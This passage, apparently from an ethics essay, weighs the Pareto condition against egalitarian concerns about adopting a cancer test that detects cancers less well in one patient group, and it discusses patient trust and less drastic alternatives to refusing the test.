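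People on both sides can accept this calculation, because B does end up worse off. A defender of the Pareto condition would watch the share of B's cancers that are found and act when it falls. The egalitarian can answer that the gap widens on the first day, while a hospital watching only B's rate will act after some patients have already left. Trust may also be harder to win back than to keep. This is a good argument for treating a wider gap as a warning and asking B's patients how they see the new test. It supports refusing the test only if they are likely to leave in large numbers and nothing less drastic, such as explaining the test or working on a better one for B, would persuade them to stay.
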